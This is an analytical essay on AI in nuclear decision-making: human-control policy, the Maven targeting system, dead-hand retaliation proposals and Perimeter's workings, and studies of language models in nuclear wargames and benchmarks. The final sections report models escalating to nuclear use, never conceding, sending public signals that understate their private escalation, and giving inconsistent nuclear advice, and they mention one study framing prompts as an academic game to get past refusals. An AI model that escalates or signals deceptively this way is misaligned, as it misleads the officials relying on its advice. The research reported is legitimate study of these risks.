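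The Pentagon applies a different standard to conventional weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, in force since January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who helped draft it as a Pentagon official, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which wrongly implies that a person supervises a weapon all the way to impact. Saalman warns that having two standards could cause confusion over equipment used by both nuclear and conventional forces. A bomber crew might use the same planning software for conventional and nuclear missions, and officials would have to decide which standard the software had to meet.

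### AI in nuclear systems so far

Public sources suggest that AI still plays a small role in American nuclear operations. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that the use of AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. As an example of nuclear work that was continuing, they cited protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack. They argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks, and they regard promises of human control as a valuable first step but think much work remains.

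Apart from long-standing automation in early warning, Saalman's survey of public documents found signs of AI in maintenance and planning for B-52 bombers and in diagnosing faults in communications equipment. The agency that looks after American warheads uses AI to model how they age. These uses are far removed from a launch decision. If a program wrongly predicts that a part will fail, the air force temporarily loses the use of an aircraft.

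Saalman also reports that China has built AI into radars and early-warning aircraft to help with decisions. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes largely from technical journals, industry and the press.

### Maven in the war against Iran

Armed forces have gone much further with AI advice in conventional war. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), Ukraine uses Delta and other systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, and Israel used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, people made the most important choice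 when they set that level, before any particular target came up.

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System. It combines data from many sources, uses image recognition and other machine learning to help identify targets, and passes the information to commanders. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The time needed to identify a target accurately fell by a factor of 100.

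In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively. Senior commanders received information for a decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Kahn and colleagues call this kind of software a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short period. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

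Maven follows the official model, in which AI informs and a human decides. It is also the best available evidence of how people use the time AI saves. In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of that time to strike more targets, which made military sense because a commander in a conventional war has many targets and gains by hitting them quickly. The war shows that faster analysis doesn't by itself lead to longer deliberation. It does not prove that a president facing a missile warning would waste the extra minutes, because the president has one decision to make and gains nothing by making it early.

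These figures measure speed and staff numbers, not how often Maven was wrong or how often a commander rejected its output. When 20 people do the work of 2,000, fewer people might notice a mistake. Agahi's account of the Minab school strike points to the same danger. In a conventional war, commanders can at least examine the results of one strike before ordering the next, and developers can use those results to correct the software, but neither would have that chance after a nuclear launch.

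### When advice settles the decision

A president could keep the final say but have little real choice if software had already shaped the evidence and the options. Isabelle Williams raises this problem in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), asking what human control would mean if leaders relied on assessments that AI had written, or if events moved too fast for them to follow without AI.

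Peters's imaginary forecast is a good test, since Peters intends it as only one input to the decision. The model puts the total chance of a nuclear response to an attack on Hainan at 12%. If the figure had been 1%, a commander might well have ordered the attack, so the choice could depend on a number that nobody can check. Planners would need to see 24 comparable strikes without a nuclear reply to be 95% confident that the true risk was below 12%, and there have been no comparable strikes.

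Human experts have no such record to learn from either, and their guesses may be no better. But an estimate of "10%" looks more like a measurement than an adviser's "I doubt they would go nuclear", which is plainly an opinion. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an enemy's reactions better than people can, but nobody currently has a way to find out whether it does.

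A forecast can still be useful if planners ignore its percentages. If the forecast includes a Chinese reaction they had overlooked, they can judge from their own knowledge whether it is plausible, without having to trust the model.

A list of options is harder to check, because people can examine the options in front of them but may not notice that one is missing. Kimball of the Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus" that neglect creative solutions. A program that ranked strikes by their military effect, for example, might not list waiting an hour or telephoning the enemy's leader. The president could still choose either, but would have to think of it within a few minutes. Human planners also leave options out, and a program could improve their list by suggesting more. The danger is greatest when the software decides which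 options to remove.

Leaders may also use the advice selectively. In Saltini's exercises, participants tended to trust AI when it agreed with what they already believed. (Other researchers have run experiments on how readily people follow a machine's advice.)

### Making human control real

Williams proposes independent, periodic examinations of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, called fail-safe reviews, to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Williams argues that AI undermines such assumptions. Nuclear operators often don't understand advanced AI, and the people who build it generally don't understand nuclear operations, so a review team would need both kinds of expert. It would also have to examine the intelligence and cyber systems that feed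 into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as well as NC3 itself.

A review of this kind could find that an AI-written summary was reaching the president unlabelled. But reviews happen at intervals, while commercial developers can change a model at any time. Unless the armed forces froze the version the reviewers examined, the findings would soon be out of date.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a risk assessment for each use of AI, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation or weaken deterrence. Modelling the age of a warhead would need less scrutiny than interpreting a missile warning, although a poorly protected model could still leak secrets about the weapon. The assessors would run three kinds of test:

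- They would measure how often the system invents false information, under realistic conditions and with data like those it would handle in service, some of which may be secret.
- They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they relied on it too much.
- They would attack it, for example with corrupted training data or deceptive inputs, and observe how both the software and its operators responded.

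The second test addresses the weak point most directly because it examines people and software together. A program could pass every technical test and still mislead an exhausted officer. The proposal is less convincing on who would do the assessing. Strategic Command would help write the framework and then apply it to systems it wants to use. The memo would also involve the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA, and give both a role in the council that oversees American nuclear weapons. Both have relevant expertise, but they belong to the same department as Strategic Command. The independent audits Kimball calls for, along with regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, would help make up for that lack of independence.

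Participants in Saltini's exercises wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data, which would protect the evidence behind a decision. A stronger arrangement would have some analysts judge the original data before seeing the AI's conclusion. Planners could likewise draft their own list of options before seeing the AI's. French military planning also includes preparing forces to keep operating without AI in extreme situations. Staff who practise this are more likely to keep the skills needed to challenge the software.

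Saltini goes further, proposing that the NPT nuclear states suspend the integration of high-risk models into NC3. These would probably include large language models, because they are opaque and can produce false statements that sound confident. Simpler programs could continue under human oversight. The suspension would be close to the stricter ban that some critics want, but it would apply only to particular kinds of AI and could end if the technology became reliable.

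Most of these safeguards take time. In peacetime, officials can spend months reviewing software, testing it and rehearsing with it. During a crisis, on Blair's timeline, a second team would have about three minutes to reach its own view of a warning before the first report was due. If the president were willing to wait for the first explosions, that team could compare satellite, radar and other evidence and correct an early mistake. A president determined to launch before the missiles landed would have to rely almost entirely on checks officials had made before the crisis.

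## The case for automated retaliation

A few American strategists want the president to decide how to retaliate before a crisis begins. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), is the best-known proposal. The president would choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance, and AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the launch. "Dead hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died. Most of the reaction to the proposal was critical. Lowther (2019) explained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that he and McGiffin had picked a provocative title to draw readers into the subject.

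### Shrinking warning times

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin fear that newer weapons will leave too little time for any president to respond. They quote an engineer at RAND, a research organisation, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. (At five times the speed of sound, it would cover roughly 550 kilometres in that time, so it would have to be launched from fairly close by.) Stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and change course might escape radar and destroy command posts before anyone knew of the attack.

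The article considers three other solutions. The United States could prepare to absorb a first strike, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains, but many Americans would die, possibly including the country's leaders. It could strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which Lowther and McGiffin call antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little warning as the United States and a reason to negotiate. That would fail if one of them, such as China, refused to take part. An AI system is the fourth option, and Lowther and McGiffin write that they care less about which option the government chooses than about whether it faces the problem.

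Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described how the system would work. Soon after an election, the president and advisers would go through possible attack scenarios and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would speed up the analysis of warning data and remind the president of the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the enemy so.

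Their strongest point is that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises of the nuclear command system, so a president would face the decision for the first time during a real attack. Manual mode would help, and so would ordinary rehearsals.

Lowther and McGiffin say that automatic mode would not give AI the authority to decide, because the president would already have chosen every response. But the software would still determine whether an attack was happening and which scenario it resembled. If an enemy did something the president had never considered, the software would carry out the response planned for the closest scenario. Faster software also would not help against a missile that no sensor had detected. A machine could answer that kind of attack only by reacting to the explosions, as the Soviet designers intended.

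### How Perimeter worked

Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details. It worked in this order:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a message to a radio bunker near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles and allowed the bunker to operate independently.
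2. Equipment at the bunker monitored its link to the General Staff and checked for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If it registered explosions and the link was broken, it put together a launch order with the unlock codes. A small crew had to carry out certain mechanical procedures.
4. A buried antenna transmitted the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away.
5. The rockets launched automatically and flew over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order.
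6. The missiles that had survived fired when they received it, without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. The first was a command rocket that relayed a launch order from space to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The exercise proved that the radio relay worked, but not that the sensors would recognise an attack, since that would have required real nuclear explosions.

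Perimeter was only semi-automatic, since someone had to switch it on and the bunker had a crew. Sources disagree about how much the crew decided. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, contains two conflicting interviews. In 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the rockets and that nobody needed to push a button. In 1993 Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it and that Korobushin had advised against it.

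The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Citing a third Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, Rijmenants (2010) reports that the "dead hand" was one of two ways to trigger the command rockets. The Soviet Union could therefore have deployed the rockets without the fully automatic trigger. That would fit the more recent description in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), in which the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker once it had detected an explosion and lost contact with the leadership.

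The United States dealt with the same danger by giving some generals advance authority to retaliate. The Soviet leadership kept all authority at the top and would not accept this, so it turned to machines (Blair, 2014). The United States also had rockets that could broadcast a launch order, but they had no automatic trigger, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

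Supporters argue that a dead hand can prevent an accidental war. A leader who is certain of retaliation can wait when a warning looks doubtful, and Lowther and McGiffin think Perimeter gave Soviet leaders this confidence. Soviet practice offers little support for the idea, because the Soviet Union kept launch on warning alongside Perimeter. Korobushin said that the missile forces prepared to fire before American missiles landed, and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Perimeter might still have made a nervous leader more patient.

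### What is known of it today

Russia has confirmed little about Perimeter beyond its existence. The system is designed to launch missiles from silos and submarines if the normal command systems have been destroyed. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the defence ministry's website dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986, and that the commander of the missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that it was still on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, later said that Russia had modernised it, according to an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that Perimeter uses AI software. The reports do not establish whether this is machine learning or a rule-based program like those the Soviet designers used, or whether a crew could still stop a launch.

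### Tying one's hands

Perimeter was meant to make retaliation possible after the leaders had died. A machine could also make a threat more believable while leaders are still alive. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

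Suppose country A has seized some territory and threatens a nuclear attack if country B intervenes. The payoffs below are invented.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B stays out | +5 | −5 |
| B intervenes and A does not launch | −5 | 0 |
| B intervenes and A launches | −100 | −100 |

If a person controls A's weapons, A's threat to launch is not credible. Once B has intervened, A loses 5 by doing nothing or 100 by launching, so it does nothing. B can predict this, so it intervenes. If A has handed the launch decision to a machine, B loses 100 by intervening or 5 by staying out, so it stays out.

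The machine can deter B even if B isn't sure that it is on. If B puts the chance at *q*, intervening has an expected loss of 100*q*, which is more than 5 whenever *q* is above 5%. Switching on the machine improves A's result from −5 to +5 if B gives way, but a chance of about 10% that the machine launches by mistake would cancel that gain. If B intervenes anyway, both countries suffer the attack that neither wanted.

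Leaders can also commit themselves to retaliating by making public threats, putting forces on high alert or giving officers the authority to launch, but a person still has to choose to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter on how a computer differs: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". Automatic retaliation is an old idea. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn called an arrangement for automatic mutual destruction a "Homicide Pact Machine", in a passage reprinted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

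The theory gives only limited support to a defensive dead hand. Most governments already believe that a nuclear state would answer a nuclear attack on its own territory, so a machine adds little to that threat except a better chance of carrying it out. It adds much more to a threat that is otherwise hard to believe, such as one to start a nuclear war over a neighbour's territory.

### Three experiments on a Russian threat

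Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this second kind. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one of two main versions of a Russian nuclear threat. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would make the final decision, and AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second added that the automated system was on. Participants then estimated how likely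 Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support Britain in defying it.

Automation raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying him, perhaps because NATO members have promised to defend Estonia and some people thought Putin was bluffing.

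The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because a real system would probably have some override. For the second experiment, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who made the final decision and recruited about 1,060 other citizens. In October 2024, they gave the revised wording to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because this group was small, each MP responded to both versions, in random order.

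| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO defies it | Up 12.3 points | Up | None: about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying it | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | Not statistically significant |

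Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Their theory is that automation makes a threat more believable, which makes people more willing to give way. Only the first experiment clearly shows both effects. In the second, people found the threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to give way. The MPs were more willing to give way but did not think nuclear use was more likely.

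Schwartz and Horowitz offer two possible explanations for the MPs' answers. The MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation. The MPs might also have guessed what the researchers were looking for because they saw both versions, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports this kind of design.

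They had expected automation to provoke a backlash, but in the first two experiments it did not significantly increase participants' sense of threat from Russia, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament compared with the ordinary nuclear threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the work, did find all three effects when it compared the automated threat with a vague one that never mentioned nuclear use. An aggressor that had already made an explicit nuclear threat might therefore provoke little additional backlash by automating it.

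The experiments measured what people say about an imaginary crisis and tested a threat made to protect a conquest, so they provide no direct evidence for the defensive system Lowther and McGiffin want. Schwartz and Horowitz think states should prepare for a rival that might try automation, but they do not recommend it for anyone.

### Accidents

An automatic system that responded to warnings would be exposed to every false alarm from its sensors, such as those Soviet satellites produced in 1983. Lowther and McGiffin propose having several differently designed algorithms assess the same data and bringing in a human if they disagree. Suppose each of three algorithms wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on one day in a billion. But if a tenth of those errors came from a cause that fooled all three, such as misleading data from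 one satellite, they would agree on a false attack about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years.

A system that waits for nuclear explosions is much harder to set off by mistake. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger Perimeter, Korobushin replied that the system was off except in a crisis. That protects against accidents in peacetime, but in a crisis the system would be on, and a single accidental or terrorist explosion might also cut the link to the leadership. RAND's scenarios for an accidental launch include a mistaken signal from the Russian system.

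Russian designers have argued the opposite, that people are the weaker part of the system. Ryabikhin reports that the warning satellites were originally going to have a visual channel so that operators could judge a launch for themselves. The designers dropped it, arguing that leading experts had written and repeatedly checked the algorithm, while operators had less training and might be emotional. Operators can still object that a warning is wrong. The designers have a point about judgement under stress, but experts can write rules only for situations they foresee.

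### Proof, aggression and control

Automated retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy believes that the system is on. In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that it was, but a real government would have to rely on its own spies and its enemy's claims. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or tell its rivals in private. None of these would prove that the leader had no secret way to turn it off. A state could also claim to have a system it had never built, and get some of the benefit without the danger. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system top secret for years, which suggests that it cared more about being able to retaliate than about frightening Washington.

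A convincing system would be useful to aggressors too. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as fundamentally defensive but warns that Russia could use automation to take territory from a NATO member and deter the other members from helping. Nuclear threats have often failed to protect such gains. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, and India fought back. Automation might make a similar gamble look more promising, but if both sides automated, neither leader could back down.

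Leaders may not want to give up that much control. Lowther and McGiffin admit that some readers will doubt a president would agree to choose responses in advance. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that using nuclear weapons is inherently a political decision, which depends on the president's judgement of the situation at home and abroad. A choice made just after an election could not reflect a crisis three years later. The automatic mode might also conflict with the principle in the 2025 defence act that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions", unless switching the mode on counted as such an action.

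### Submarines and surviving communications

If the United States lost its land-based missiles, it could still retaliate from submarines. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, though AI may eventually make them easier to track. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, says the United States has also planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. He concludes that automating retaliation would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He thinks Russia might see it differently because its leaders are less confident that their officers would carry out an order to retaliate.

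A president who can rely on the submarines does not have to respond in six minutes, which answers much of the argument about warning time. But an order might still not reach the submarines. Blair wanted the government to build a command network that would survive a first strike, and to give up launch on warning. Such a network would address the same weakness that a dead hand is meant to fix, while leaving the decision to a person.

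A country with few or no submarines has a harder choice. If one strike could destroy both its leadership and its communications, it might have to launch on warning, give its officers authority to fire, or build an automatic system like Perimeter. A system that waits for explosions at least avoids acting on a false radar or satellite warning, provided that the country's leaders trust it enough not to launch on warning themselves.

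## How AI models behave in simulated crises

Even if a person always makes the final decision, an AI adviser that kept recommending force could make escalation more likely. Researchers have tested large language models for this tendency in two ways. Some have the models play wargames, with each player making decisions for one side in an imagined conflict. Others ask the models what a state should do in a written scenario. The results seem to conflict. In the best-known series of wargames, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of games. In the largest set of test questions, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

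### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing their actions from a list of 27 that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

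GPT-4-Base escalated the most of the five models. It was also the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The models in both 2024 studies are now long out of date.

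### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons, and the other had larger conventional forces.

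Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the crisis, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to predict events.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. They chose from 30 actions, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

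| Highest level the model reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games.

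These figures somewhat overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons, because Payne counted every action at or above limited nuclear use, and two of the higher actions are only threats. Payne mentions only three such threats that came before any nuclear use, so the figure of 20 games is probably about right, but the rates for individual models could be further off.

The figures also include accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

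The models chose from a list of actions that included eight ways of conceding or withdrawing, but no model chose any of the eight in about 650 decisions. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the most conciliatory action any of them took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 7% of actions. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

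The models' public signals matched their actions about 70% of the time. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of conflict, but once it moved to nuclear actions, it usually went further than it had announced. An opponent that relied on Claude's early record would have underestimated how far it would escalate.

The models did not always escalate that far. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute that tested its alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one was slowly losing territory.

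### Deadlines and instructions to win

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained in one situation may be dangerous in another.

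The deadline may not have been the only cause, because those scenarios also described more desperate situations. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, defeat would destroy the regime and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

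A simpler experiment does separate them. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), four models played 320 games in which each player could only attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking while the other held back, and worst by holding back while the other attacked. Both did better if neither attacked than if both did. Every game had a limit of ten rounds, but only some players knew it.

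| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% |

Game theory predicts the last result. In the tenth and final round, attacking is the better choice whatever the other player does, because there are no later rounds for it to affect. If both players expect an attack in round ten, they have no reason to hold back in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Knowing when the game would end was therefore enough to make war universal. The reduction in war when players could exchange messages is more encouraging, because the messages were not binding.

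Payne's scoring also gave the models a reason to avoid concessions. The side that used less force usually lost territory, and the rules did not separately penalize civilian deaths. The models were also told that a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite new challenges. Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for the models to concede than to escalate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the models could also have avoided concessions because they understood these incentives.

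*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence for this explanation. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their games, two nuclear-armed countries had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the countries tested or displayed nuclear weapons but avoided war. They also avoided war in the second, where one country had acquired new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson gave that country the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

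League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the question. They propose running several hundred games with one fixed model, varying whether it is given set goals and whether it must choose its moves from a list. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the game's design.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation more to their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts private. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict a war between human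 leaders, but it matters less when judging an AI adviser, because the aim is then to learn how the model behaves.

The games reward winning, which explains some of the models' aggression but doesn't make it harmless. A government at war also has aims, and its staff would put them in the prompt. An officer who asks which option is most likely to recover lost territory gives the model much the same objective as League and Dawson did.

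### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues built the largest test so far of AI advice on nuclear decisions, in a project by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the company Scale AI. Scale AI writes in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions. Since seven nuclear states have promised human control, the results matter mainly for AI advice.

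Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on research into past crises. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate. The others concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from acquiring them. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses.

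In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

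Jensen and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same answer every time.

| Model | Prompts on which all five answers agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
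| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Requiring all five answers to agree is a strict standard. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would meet it on only about 44% of prompts. The second column is more worrying. On about a quarter of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. The researchers changed only the order of the options between runs, and order had little effect on the escalation answers.

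Variation in a model's answers to the same question would matter even if its average advice were mild. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of recommending a nuclear option in a particular crisis. If five officers each ask it separately, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of them receives that advice. If only one officer asks and receives it, the staff may never discover that the model usually gives a different answer.

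Inconsistency and aggression sometimes occur together. DeepSeek chose nuclear options more often than most of the models, and 78% of those choices came on prompts where it also gave a non-nuclear answer. But Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use most often, so a government that chose a model for its consistency could get consistently bad advice.

A model's aggression varies from one subject to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons.

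### Changing the country or the language

In the same study, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models, all except Claude, chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. Some of these differences may be sensible, because states have different forces and doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias.

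Additional wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

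Advice that changes with the language of the prompt is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose only the last move. A launch would destroy the opponent and win immediately, with no possible retaliation. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, but it did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

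The table gives the share of 30 runs in which a model launched, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | When losing | When level | When winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

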